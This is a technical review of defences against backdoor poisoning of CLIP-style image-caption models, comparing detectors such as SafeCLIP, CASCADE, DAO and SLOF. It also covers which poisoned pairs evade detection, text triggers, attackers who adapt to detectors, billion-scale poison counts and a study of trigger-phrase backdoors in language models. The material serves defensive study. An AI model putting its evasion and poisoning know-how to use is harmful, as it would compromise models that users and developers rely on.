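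Yang and colleagues found that each warm-up epoch takes about as long as an ordinary CLIP epoch, and fitting the curves takes about a third of one. Each later update of the safe set adds a tenth of an epoch. The six warm-up epochs and the fitting would add about 13% to a 48-epoch run, far less than a second training run. Chen and colleagues measured a much larger overhead. In their comparison, SafeCLIP took more than 41 hours and RoCLIP nearly 14, a gap they attribute to SafeCLIP's heavy use of altered copies.

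SafeCLIP's warmed-up encoder would probably be a bad choice for computing SLOF or DAO, because the warm-up is meant to keep the embedding of a dog image with a trigger patch close to those of other dog images.

### An encoder trained elsewhere

If the defender already has a trained CLIP model from another source, they can skip the first run. The simplest filter that uses such a model drops every pair whose image and caption have a low similarity under it. Yang and colleagues object that this filter needs a clean pretrained model, which may not be available, and a threshold that varies with the attack.

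CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to solve the threshold problem in two stages. The first uses ClipCap, an image-captioning model, to turn the image's embedding into an embedding of a suitable text. Write x for the image, t for its caption in the dataset and t̂ for the generated text. The score is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{sim}(x,\hat{t}\,) - \text{sim}(x,t)\,\right|$$

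where sim is cosine similarity. Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the generated text. An honest caption with a similarity of 0.27 gives a score of 0.03, and a banana caption with a similarity of 0.10 gives 0.20. The generated text serves as a baseline for how well any text can match this particular image.

CASCADE then fits three bell curves to the scores. It treats pairs that have more than an 80% probability of belonging to the curve centered on the lowest scores as clean, uses the 100 highest-scoring pairs as examples of poison, and considers the rest doubtful.

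In the second stage, CASCADE compares the captions of the doubtful pairs with those of the 100 examples. All the poisoned captions in a single-target attack are about the same thing, so they form a tight cluster in the text embeddings. For each doubtful caption, CASCADE computes α, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the example captions. It computes the same number α<sub>i</sub> for each example caption, compared with the other 99. Then

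$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of examples with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha}{101}$$

If only two examples have an α at least as high as a doubtful caption's, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. The caption is farther from the cluster than nearly all the examples, so CASCADE keeps the pair at a cutoff of 0.05. If 60 examples have an α that high, p is about 0.60 and CASCADE rejects the pair.

This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that with a cutoff of 0.05, a poisoned pair has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, provided that it and the examples are random draws from the same set of poisoned pairs. The examples aren't random draws, though, because CASCADE chooses the pairs whose images fit their captions worst. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the assumption as an idealisation. They found that between 92% and 98% of the 100 examples were poisoned, depending on the attack,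 and that detection usually still worked when many more of the examples were clean. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has accepted as clean.

CASCADE's second stage is likely to reject many clean banana pairs when the first stage is inconclusive, because their captions also lie close to the poisoned ones. These rejections hardly affect the AUC, but they could make the final model worse at recognising bananas without visibly changing its average accuracy over 1,000 classes.

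Detection takes 12 minutes with an encoder that someone else has already trained. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on four consumer graphics cards (NVIDIA 4090s).

### Checking the comparison with DAO

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on CC3M with nine attacks at a poison rate of 0.5%, or roughly 16,500 pairs. They report an average AUC of 98.67% for CASCADE and 92.94% for DAO. The table shows six of the attacks, with false positive rates at a threshold that catches every poisoned pair. The third column is calculated from the second.

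| Attack | DAO, false positives | Lowest AUC consistent with that | DAO, reported AUC | CASCADE, false positives | CASCADE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.06% | 97.94% | 95.27% | 3.54% | 99.99% |
| Blend | 3.33% | 96.67% | 84.50% | 3.20% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | 7.32% | 92.68% | 95.59% | 3.63% | 99.99% |
| SIG | 5.59% | 94.41% | 96.06% | 3.22% | 99.99% |
| Clean-label | 18.94% | 81.06% | 82.74% | 11.51% | 94.53% |
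| BadCLIP | 8.68% | 91.32% | 94.24% | 15.44% | 93.58% |
| *Average of all nine* | *7.85%* | – | *92.94%* | *5.79%* | *98.67%* |

DAO's reported AUC and false positive rate contradict each other for two attacks. For the patch attack, a threshold that catches every poisoned pair reportedly flags only 2.06% of the clean ones. Every poisoned pair would then rank above at least 97.94% of the clean pairs, so the AUC would have to be at least 97.94%, but the reported AUC is 95.27%. For Blend, the reported AUC is 12 points below the minimum implied by its false positive rate. If the false positive rates are right, DAO's average AUC is at least 94.6%. If the AUCs are right, the reported false positive rates for these two attacks are too low.

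CASCADE's advantage is smaller in false positive rates. To catch every poisoned pair, it would discard about 190,000 clean pairs on average, while DAO would discard about 258,000. DAO did better on the patch and on BadCLIP.

The results for other baselines raise further doubts. Chen and colleagues write that they re-ran every competing defence with its official code under the same settings. Yet seven of their false positive rates for Anti-Backdoor Learning and SafeCLIP's detector are identical to figures that Huang and colleagues had published for lower poison rates and 95% rather than 100% detection. Both papers also report some identical AUCs for SafeCLIP's detector (83.42% for the patch, 57.01% for Blend and 82.15% for SIG) and Anti-Backdoor Learning (60.07% for Blend, 56.07% for WaNet and 56.88% for SIG).

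Two of these SafeCLIP figures, 83.42% and 57.01%, also appear in another of Chen and colleagues' tables, this time as the share of poisoned pairs detected at a poison rate of 0.6%. That table also reports that DAO detects exactly 98.16% of the patched pairs at each of four poison rates. Separate experiments are unlikely to match to two decimals this often, so some of the baseline figures were probably copied. The ranking of the methods deserves little weight until another group repeats the comparison.

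The simplest filter, plain similarity between image and caption, had an AUC above 99% for seven of the nine attacks, a finding that depends less on the DAO figures. But catching the last few poisoned pairs meant flagging between 29% and 65% of clean pairs. That rate depends on the single best-hidden pair among some 16,500. An attacker who patches that many random photographs will probably include a few that show fruit, and a banana caption fits those reasonably well. Li, Xiao and colleagues' good results with an image-caption filter also support the general approach.

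### Fine-tuning or pretraining

Chen and colleagues then trained a model on the pairs CASCADE had kept. Average attack success fell from 80.37% to 0.12%, compared with 3.71% after filtering with DAO. But they probably didn't train their models from scratch. Their model trained on clean data classifies 59.69% of ImageNet correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues reached 19.4% and Huang and colleagues about 17% by training on CC3M alone. On Stanford Cars, the model trained after CASCADE filtering reaches 55.8% accuracy, compared with about 1% for Huang and colleagues' models. Chen and colleagues also trained for only 10 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Yang and colleagues used a rate five times higher for SafeCLIP's warm-up, and they chose that rate because it changes the model so little.

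All this suggests that they fine-tuned a CLIP model already trained on far more data. One result fits this explanation badly. When they kept only the pairs that the first stage had accepted as clean, accuracy was 30.15%, which is surprisingly low for a model that started near 60% and was then gently fine-tuned on mostly clean data.

If the filtered data was used for fine-tuning, the downstream results concern a different problem from the one Huang and colleagues studied. The results show that filtering can keep a backdoor out of an already good model during further training. Discarding pairs can harm a model trained from scratch more, and such a model may learn a trigger from fewer poisoned pairs.

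An attacker can also download public encoders. Chen and colleagues simulated this by optimising a faint trigger until triggered images resembled the target captions under a frozen CLIP model. CASCADE's AUC fell to 95.77%, and to 93.85% when the attacker also replaced the template captions with varied descriptions of the target. After filtering, the first attack still succeeded 8.5% of the time and the second 11.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the captioning model helps because the attacker optimised the trigger against CLIP's embeddings, not ClipCap's. An attacker who knew which captioning model the defender used could presumably optimise against both.

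### A direct test of exposure

The obvious experiment is to compute SLOF or DAO twice for the same poisoned pairs, once with an encoder trained on them and once with an encoder trained without the trigger. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. Chen and colleagues use a pretrained encoder for CASCADE but don't say which encoder they used for DAO. Their results show that DAO keeps much of its detection power without exposure to the poison only if they used the pretrained encoder, rather than one they had fine-tuned on the poison.

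Li, Xiao and colleagues' chance-level result may be the closest to a direct test, because they assume the defender has public pretrained encoders. The result is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 95% on an unexposed encoder, but the two experiments also used different amounts of data.

Huang and colleagues have published a backdoored model that they trained on CC3M with a clean-label patch attack on "banana" at a poison rate of 0.1%. To test whether training on the poisoned data affects how well an encoder detects it, a researcher could recreate the poisoned dataset and score it with this model and with one of the same design trained on clean CC3M. Scoring would take about one GPU-hour per encoder, and training the clean model about 100. Using OpenAI's CLIP in place of the clean model would avoid that training, but the results would be harder to interpret because CLIP is also a much stronger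 encoder.

### When the filter has a backdoor of its own

A defender who uses someone else's encoder has to trust the data it was trained on. Large public CLIP models were also trained on web data, and Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in all ten datasets they examined. If the attacker's images reached both the defender's dataset and the encoder's training data, the supposedly independent encoder has learned the same trigger.

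Xu and colleagues tested this situation, though on labelled datasets, where the final model is an ordinary classifier. Their defence treats an image as poisoned if the probability that a public CLIP model assigns to its label is among the lowest 10%, which exposes false labels. It also treats an image as poisoned if its loss is among the lowest 10% in a classifier trained on the suspect data for five epochs, which exposes triggers. The defence then trains the classifier to forget those images.

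They planted a patch backdoor in the dataset and another in the CLIP model that served as the filter:

| Backdoor in the CLIP filter | Accuracy of the final classifier | Success of the dataset's trigger | Success of the filter's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, different target | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Same trigger, same target | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

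The last row is the hardest case because the backdoored CLIP model's predictions match every false label, so it provides no signal. The defence still works because the classifier trained on the suspect data reveals the trigger. This is encouraging for defences that use two signals, but the test covers one simple trigger, and Xu and colleagues used a standard poison rate of 5% for such attacks.

The second signal may also be missing in contrastive training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses essentially the same signal, failed against the patch on CC3M. CASCADE gets no signal from a model trained on the suspect data. If its encoder had learned the attacker's trigger and target, the patched dog image would be embedded near the banana captions, and the text generated from it would probably be about bananas too. The pair would look consistent and pass the first stage.

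Unlike a caption check, an outlier score should work better with an encoder that has the same backdoor than with a clean one, because the backdoored encoder separates dog images with the trigger patch from ordinary dog images. A defender with enough compute to train an encoder on the suspect data first could use that encoder for the outlier score and an independent one for the caption check, then discard the pairs that either method flags. Each method would cover a case in which the other is expected to fail, but using both would discard more clean pairs.

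The independent encoder doesn't need to be very accurate. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until it classified only 7.5% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, and attack success still stayed at or below 5%. But the encoder does need some ability to recognise the kind of images in the dataset. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, CLIP recognised 13.4% of the digits, barely better than guessing, and one of the three attacks tested still succeeded 100% of the time. A defender with medical scans or satellite images could have the same problem with a general-purpose encoder.

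A defender can check a third-party encoder with *BackdoorIDS*, which needs no clean data or further training. But the method can reveal the backdoor only if the defender gives it an image with the trigger. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 training images would contain one such image on average, and the method has to compute a series of embeddings for every image in the sample.

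## Which poisoned pairs the detectors miss

Training on poisoned data makes patched photographs stand out only if the encoder gives the patch more weight than everything else in the picture. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) explains why ordinary classifiers tend to do this. To move a photograph of a dog into the attacker's class, the model has to override all the evidence that it shows a dog, so it learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger. Clean photographs lack that signal, so the poisoned ones separate from them in embedding space. Outlier scores seem to depend on the same effect in CLIP. They miss more poisoned pairs when the trigger has little contrary evidence to override or when several triggers have different targets, and there is little separation to detect when the trigger is in the caption.

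### When the captions are true

On CC3M, with a ResNet-50 and a poison rate of 0.07%, Huang and colleagues measured an AUC of 97.10% for SLOF on the clean-label attack, which leaves the captions unchanged, and 99.86% on the ordinary patch attack. The false positive rate at 95% detection differs much more, at 11.23% for the clean-label attack and 0.25% for the ordinary patch. To catch about 1,530 of the 1,610 pairs poisoned by the clean-label attack, the defender would have to discard about 258,000 clean pairs, or roughly 170 for each poisoned pair caught.

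These pairs are probably harder to find because the encoder can match a patched image of a banana to its caption without relying on the patch. The captions may also mention different details, such as a market or a monkey, which the encoder has to represent to match each image with its own caption. This should keep the patched images close to clean photographs of markets and monkeys. In the ordinary attack, by contrast, the false captions come from templates that mention only a banana.

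Huang and colleagues suggest that varied captions may explain why Cognitive Distillation fails on this attack (AUC 48.68%), but they don't apply that explanation to the outlier scores. Their two patch attacks differ both in whether the captions are true and in how varied they are, so the results can't show which matters more.

Detection is clearly worse on the two larger datasets:

| Dataset | Encoder's accuracy | Attack success | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | SafeCLIP's detector |
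|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 17.1% | 95.0% | 96.75% | 97.10% | 97.06% | 46.93% |
| CC12M | 27.7% | 91.5% | 87.86% | 89.73% | 89.66% | 40.88% |
| RedCaps | 30.4% | 94.9% | 87.58% | 89.25% | 89.07% | 44.66% |

Dataset size can't be the whole reason, because SLOF's AUC for the other triggers stayed at 99.5% or higher on CC12M. Better encoders may be part of the reason. The models trained on CC12M and RedCaps recognise ordinary images more accurately, so they may embed an image of a patched banana closer to images of clean bananas. If so, clean-label attacks would be even harder to detect with the much stronger encoders that companies deploy. But three datasets that also differ in content are weak evidence for a trend.

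On CC3M, removing the top 10% of pairs by DAO score must have left more than 80 poisoned pairs, because catching 95% of the poisoned pairs would have required removing more than 11% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining pairs still didn't produce a working backdoor, probably because a clean-label attack needs far more than 80 poisoned pairs.

The same cut might not be enough on CC12M. An AUC of 89.66% means that, on average, about 10% of clean pairs rank above a poisoned one, so going by the AUC alone, most of the poison could survive. At a poison rate of 0.07%, about 8,400 of the 12 million pairs are poisoned. If a fifth of them survived, that would be about as many as the attacker planted in CC3M. Huang and colleagues didn't retrain a model on filtered CC12M, so the outcome is unknown.

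Checking whether images match their captions doesn't help either. SafeCLIP's detector does this, and it performs worse than chance on all three datasets. A photograph of a banana still matches a caption about a banana when there is a small checkered square in the corner. Adding a caption check to an outlier score therefore helps little against this attack.

### Several triggers with several targets

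Huang and colleagues also planted three triggers in the same dataset: the patch, the Nashville filter and WaNet's warping. In one version all three triggers had the same target, and in the other each had its own target. The overall poison rate was 0.1% in both versions.

| Dataset | SLOF, one target | SLOF, three targets |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 99.66% | 98.74% |
| CC12M | 99.84% | 99.30% |
| RedCaps | 97.73% | 97.04% |

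The differences in AUC are small but in the same direction on all three datasets. On CC3M, the false positive rate at 95% detection is 0.21% (about 4,800 clean pairs) with one target and 4.36% (about 100,000) with three.

The number of poisoned neighbours can't explain this. Splitting the poison into three groups gives each poisoned pair fewer similar neighbours in its batch, which should make it look more isolated. LID, the score that such neighbours degrade most, does improve. Its AUC is 97.11% with three targets, compared with 43% to 61% for the single triggers other than the patch at the same overall poison rate.

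A weaker link between trigger and target is a more plausible cause. Each trigger is linked to its target by about 770 pairs, and the triggers no longer reinforce one another by sharing target captions. The problem may also come from just one of the three triggers, because the false positive rate depends on the 5% of poisoned pairs that are hardest to find. Here that is about 115 pairs, which could all carry the same trigger. Huang and colleagues don't report detection for each trigger separately.

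### A vision transformer instead of a ResNet

The results so far come from a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues repeated the CC3M tests with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Detection was worse for every attack, sometimes much worse. The last two columns give the false positive rate at 95% detection.

| Attack | Attack success | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | False positives, k-distance | False positives, DAO |
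|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.8% | 98.48% | 96.42% | 95.27% | 6.23% | 30.33% |
| Blend | 95.8% | 99.68% | 88.43% | 84.50% | 0.07% | 71.68% |
| SIG | 82.9% | 99.33% | 97.33% | 96.06% | 0.15% | 23.89% |
| Nashville | 41.4% | 99.06% | 97.71% | 96.83% | 1.23% | 20.04% |
| WaNet | 12.2% | 98.45% | 96.59% | 95.59% | 4.83% | 32.54% |
| Clean-label patch | 19.0% | 69.22% | 71.48% | 70.82% | 84.17% | 79.76% |
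| Three triggers, one target | 28.5% | 95.50% | 96.59% | 96.61% | 28.40% | 20.80% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 36.2% | 78.28% | 86.16% | 86.81% | 68.86% | 55.10% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 95.71% | 98.51% | 98.16% | 6.10% | 6.82% |

Several of these attacks barely worked on the transformer. The clean-label patch succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 95% for nearly the same attack on a ResNet-50 trained on the same dataset. An encoder that has hardly learned a trigger is unlikely to embed the images that carry it very differently, so poor detection and a weak backdoor may have the same cause. The missed pairs were therefore less harmful to this model, but they could still harm another, such as the ResNet-50.

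Some of the failures involved strong attacks. The patch, Blend and SIG attacks succeeded between 83% and 99.8% of the time, yet DAO had to flag between 24% and 72% of clean pairs to find 95% of the poison. A higher poison rate doesn't explain these failures. The patch attack on the transformer used a rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate in the main ResNet-50 test, but all three scores reached an AUC of 100% with the ResNet-50 at that same higher rate.

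Plain k-distance beats DAO on the first five attacks in the table. With Blend, a defender catching 95% of the poison would lose about 1,600 clean pairs using k-distance and about 1.6 million using DAO. The Blend images have some of the largest k-distances in their batches but much less unusual SLOF scores, so their neighbours must have large k-distances too. Correcting for density therefore hides them, and DAO's exponent makes the result worse, though it is unclear from the data why.

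For clean-label and multi-trigger attacks, the order reverses, and SLOF and DAO do better than k-distance. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which score to use with a transformer, whereas the choice hardly mattered with the ResNet-50.

Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training a different model. This is sensible because every attack that worked well on the transformer was easy to detect with the ResNet-50. However, they report retraining only with a ResNet-50, so they haven't shown that a transformer trained on the filtered data is free of backdoors. The suggestion also assumes that the ResNet-50 responds to any trigger the final model could learn, which held for the triggers they tried.

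They don't explain why the transformer does worse. It was slightly less accurate, at about 15% on ImageNet, and vision transformers usually need more training data than ResNets. The gap might therefore narrow on a larger dataset, but they didn't test this.

In comparing CASCADE with DAO, Chen and colleagues almost certainly took DAO's numbers from Huang and colleagues' results with the transformer, their weaker encoder. Chen and colleagues' AUCs for DAO on the patch, Blend, WaNet and SIG are identical to those in the table above, although they describe a poison rate five times as high. They also report a 98.16% detection rate for DAO at four different poison rates, which matches its AUC for targeted poisoning here. With the ResNet-50, DAO's AUC is above 99.6% for the same four triggers.

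### Triggers in the caption

An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. When a search query contains the trigger word or sentence, the backdoored model returns images the attacker chose. The poisoned pairs contain ordinary photographs, so an outlier score for the image is unlikely to flag these pairs.

Huang and colleagues concentrate on images because most known triggers are visual and because images are easier to poison in web datasets. The second reason is strong for attackers who buy expired domains, since they can't change the captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* considers attackers who instead publish complete pairs and hope that a crawler collects them. The paper argues that text triggers are more durable, since compression and cropping can damage a pattern in an image, while text usually survives copying unchanged.

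*ToxicTextCLIP* tests three attacks on models trained on a million CC3M pairs, against RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and a third defence, CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the finished model on clean pairs. One attack makes the model misclassify particular images, and the other two plant a trigger word or a trigger sentence. For the two trigger attacks, the table shows how often an image from the attacker's target class came first in the search results. Without an attack, this happened 0.38% of the time.

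| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular images | 95.8% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Trigger word | 92.7% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 29.7% |
| Trigger sentence | 98.7% | 91.2% | 86.6% | 61.0% |

SafeCLIP helped most but didn't stop any of the attacks. Counting only the first result understates how often the attacks still worked. Under SafeCLIP, a target image was still among the first ten results 67.7% of the time with the trigger word and 82.5% with the sentence. The 64.2% figure for particular images needs some caution, because the test used 24 images and no whole number of successes out of 24 gives that percentage.

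The paper also tests ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. It detected about 3.2% of the captions with the trigger sentence. This is unsurprising, since the sentence is ordinary English and removing any one word wouldn't make the caption more fluent.

None of these defences uses a neighbourhood score, so the results don't show that k-distance, SLOF or DAO would fail. The attack on particular images resembles the targeted poisoning that Huang and colleagues detected with an AUC of 99.96%, so image scores might detect it too. Scoring captions instead of images might reveal trigger words and sentences. Poisoned captions share a feature, as patched photographs do, and a text encoder trained on them might isolate them in the same way, but neither paper tests this.

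*ToxicTextCLIP* suggests two other defences. One uses a language model to look for subtle inconsistencies in captions, and the other checks whether the things a caption mentions are visible in the image. The second should also catch ordinary false captions, but it would flag many accurate web captions that mention a place, name or event not visible in the image.

### Attackers who know about the detector

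All the attacks in Huang and colleagues' main tests predate the defence, so none was designed to avoid an outlier score. To simulate an informed attacker, they trained a model with the poisoned images' SLOF scores added to the loss as a penalty. This should have made the images look ordinary, but SLOF's detection AUC rose from 99.86% to 100.0%.

The paper concludes that the detector is robust even to attackers who try to minimise the outlier scores, because an image can imitate the density around its neighbours only in a particular neighbourhood, and the detector draws a new random batch each time. An attacker would have to prepare for every possible combination of neighbours. According to the paper, this is infeasible for a dataset of millions of pairs.

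The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It used one trigger, one poison rate and one form of penalty, and the penalty evidently didn't work. One failed attempt at evasion is little evidence about other attempts. The rise of 0.14 points may also be only variation between training runs. The argument about random batches is also doubtful, because an image that lay among many clean images of the same kind would look ordinary in most batches without being tailored to each one.

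The set-up also lets the attacker control training, which Huang and colleagues call unrealistic for data poisoning. The experiment doesn't include a realistic attacker, who can change only the data.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* studies attacks that alter only the training data and are designed to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean examples. According to the paper, models tend to learn this separation from common attacks, but a backdoor can exist without it. The defences it examines work on labelled data and look for clusters within each class, so its results don't carry over directly to neighbour scores on captioned images. But its explanation of why poisoned images are usually, but not necessarily, separate from clean ones applies to both settings.

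*FLARE* (2024) found that the separation between poisoned and clean examples can be inconsistent even when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. It plotted the internal features of 2,000 random training examples from several layers of a network, at a poison rate of 10%. When a patch attack gave each class its own target, poisoned and clean examples separated in the shallow and middle layers, but less so in the deeper ones. With WaNet and the same arrangement of targets, most layers showed no clear separation. These two-dimensional plots can hide differences that a score would detect, but they suggest computing outlier scores from several layers of a CLIP encoder, rather than from only the final embedding as Huang and colleagues did.

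An attacker may not need to add a pattern to the image. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses something that already appears in ordinary photographs as the trigger, but in that paper the attacker controls the training of a classifier built on CLIP.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success above 99.9% under nineteen defences, but its tables contradict this. Success was 0.37% under SafeCLIP, which also reduced accuracy to about 15%, and between 96% and 99% under three others.

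DAO, one of the nineteen, detected 68% of the poisoned examples, compared with 78% for an ordinary patch. Liang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for it, so the 68% means little, since flagging 68% of all images at random would do as well. They also don't report attack success after removing the flagged examples.

Their test differs from Huang and colleagues' procedure in other ways. They ran DAO on at most 2,048 validation images instead of the training data, in batches of 128 with k = 64. Each neighbourhood covered half the batch, so the comparison was much less local than DAO is designed to make. The attack also started from a CLIP model already trained on 400 million pairs. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker with full control over training, although they also describe a way to attack through the data alone.

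A fairer test would introduce the backdoor only through poisoned data, train a new encoder on the poisoned dataset, and score every training pair in large random batches. It would also measure the false positive rate and the attack's success after retraining on the pairs left after filtering.

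## What changes at a billion pairs

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The Ecosyste.ms catalogue page for Huang and colleagues' code describes their method as capable of handling "millions to billions of samples", but the largest datasets on which they report results, CC12M and RedCaps, have about 12 million pairs each, roughly an eightieth of a billion. Li, Xiao and colleagues tested their filter on at most 591,753 examples. A laboratory could use such a detector on a billion pairs without publishing that, but the public case for doing so is an extrapolation from these smaller tests.

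The claim is plausible for the scoring step, because the defender scores each random batch separately, so a larger dataset only adds more batches. It is much less certain that the error rates would stay the same, or that they would still be good enough if they did.

### Most flagged pairs are clean

On CC3M, SLOF caught 95% of the pairs poisoned by the patch attack and wrongly flagged 0.25% of clean ones. If it did as well on a billion pairs, with 0.01% of them poisoned, it would catch 95,000 of the 100,000 poisoned pairs and miss 5,000. It would also flag about 2.5 million clean pairs, so only about one in 27 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

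The table adds two other cases. The first uses the clean-label figures from CC3M, which are a poison rate of 0.07% and a false positive rate of 11.23%. In the second, the attacker plants only 300 patched pairs among the billion.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Caught | Clean pairs flagged | Correct flags | Poisoned pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 0.01% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 2.5 million | 1 in 27 | 5,000 |
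| Clean-label patch, 0.07% | 700,000 | 665,000 | 112 million | 1 in 170 | 35,000 |
| Patch, 300 pairs | 300 | 285 | 2.5 million | 1 in 8,800 | 15 |

The first two ratios are the same as on CC3M because they depend on the poison rate, not the size of the dataset. The third is far worse because the poison rate has dropped to 0.00003% while the detector still flags the same share of clean pairs.

Even the first row may be too optimistic. On RedCaps, SLOF's AUC for the patch was 93.74%, so on average 6.26% of clean pairs ranked above a poisoned one. The 5% of poisoned pairs that are hardest to detect can contribute at most 5 percentage points to that average, even if every clean pair ranks above them. The other 95% must contribute at least 1.26 points, so the false positive rate at 95% detection must be at least 1.3%. In a dataset of a billion pairs, the detector would then flag at least 13 million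 clean pairs, and at most one in 140 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

A defender who only wants to discard data can accept such ratios. Each wrong flag removes one clean training pair, and 2.5 million pairs are 0.25% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of CC3M, nearly all of it clean, and average accuracy hardly changed.

A defender who wants to show that an attack took place, or to report the website behind it, needs flags that are usually right. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn against treating a pair's removal as proof that its contributor meant harm. In the first case in the table, that accusation would be wrong 26 times out of 27.

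Looking at the flagged images can help if the attack is large. A random sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 37 patched photographs in the first case and about six in the second, and a reviewer would probably notice the repeated checkered square. In the third case, the sample would have about a one in nine chance of containing any. Checking all 2.5 million flags at five seconds each would take about 3,500 hours. A large company could do this, but its reviewers might still miss a faint overlay or a slight warp.

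Searching the flagged pairs for tight groups would be quicker than reviewing every pair. If the encoder has learned the trigger, the poisoned images should lie close together, and a reviewer could look at a few images from each group. Many groups would be harmless, such as copies of a placeholder image, but the reviewer could dismiss each at a glance. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works on flagged image-caption pairs.

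### Whether the missed pairs are enough

The 5,000 missed pairs matter only if they are still enough to plant the backdoor when the defender trains the final model. At a billion pairs, that depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the dataset.

On CC3M, about 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01%, gave Carlini and Terzis's attack a 50% success rate. At a billion pairs, the 5,000 missed pairs would be plenty if the attack still needed only 300, but far too few if it needed the same share of the dataset, which would be 100,000. The required number could also fall in between. For example, it would be about 5,500 if it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, though that rate is an arbitrary choice for illustration.

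For contrastive models, the evidence favours the view that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset, but it covers only datasets of up to 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, while 75 became less effective above a million. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), 1,500 patched pairs gave a success rate of 99.7% among 500,000 pairs, 98.9% among 1.5 million and 99.9% among 3 million. These results fit the same pattern, but 1,500 is so far above the minimum needed that the test couldn't have shown whether that minimum rises slowly with dataset size.

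The share of poisoned pairs may still affect how hard the backdoor is to remove. *CleanCLIP* also fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean pairs to remove their backdoors. All three backdoors had worked almost perfectly before the fine-tuning. After one version of this defence, the attack still succeeded 24.66% of the time in the model trained on 500,000 pairs, and less often in the models trained on larger datasets with lower poison rates.

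Targeted poisoning provides the only contrastive results here from a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs. They come from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues' test on LAION-400M and look less favourable to a fixed number:

| Dataset | Poisoned pairs per target | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 targets |

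The success rates follow the poison rate more closely than they follow the number of poisoned pairs. If only the number mattered, 1,000 pairs should have done far better than three. But the LAION-400M result comes from one trained model and ten targets, and the attackers had to use whatever captions came with the expired domains. The three datasets also differ in content. The comparison therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that 300 patched pairs would be enough in a dataset of a billion.

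Larger batches may also dilute the effect of each poisoned pair, because the contrastive loss is an average over the batch. Carlini and Terzis trained with batches of 1,024 pairs, whereas OpenAI used 32,768 for the original CLIP, so each poisoned pair would contribute a thirty-second as much to the loss at each step. Larger models may offset this. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, an encoder with 30 million parameters learned the trigger more reliably than smaller ones, and a model trained on a billion pairs will probably have a much larger encoder.

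The clearest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from language models trained on text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and between 6 and 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

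In half of those runs, the researchers increased the model and the dataset together, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could have cancelled out the dilution. In the other runs, they checked this by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined success. However, a language model doesn't have to match images with captions, and it has no second encoder that could absorb the false association. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a general finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the study it cites for this trained only language models.

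A defender should probably assume that the number of poisoned pairs that survive filtering matters, because that is the more dangerous possibility and the evidence doesn't rule it out. In that case, a filter with a fixed detection rate protects less well as the attack grows. If it catches 95% of poisoned pairs, 15 of 300 survive, but an attacker who plants 6,000 still has 300 left. Planting that many isn't expensive, since at 2023 prices $1,000 would have bought control of about 230,000 images in LAION-2B-en.

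Discarding more data leaves fewer patched pairs in the training set. For CC3M, DAO's AUC of 99.86% implies that a filter that removes the top-ranked 10% would miss at most 1.4% of the patched pairs. That was three pairs out of 230, but it would be 1,400 out of 100,000. The upper limit rises to 4,600 with the AUC from CC12M and to 62,500 with the AUC from RedCaps. The true numbers could be much lower, but an almost perfect AUC on CC3M doesn't guarantee that fewer than 300 patched pairs would remain in a dataset of a billion.

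The poisoned pairs that survive filtering may be less harmful than average, since the first encoder placed them closest to clean images, but an experiment by Li, Xiao and colleagues suggests that a defender shouldn't count on this. Their filter caught about 91% of the poisoned captions from the *ToxicTextCLIP* attack on a 100,000-pair version of CC3M. Removing only the poisoned pairs it had caught lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%. The missed 9% were clearly enough for the attack to succeed, although each figure comes from a single training run and the triggers were in the text.

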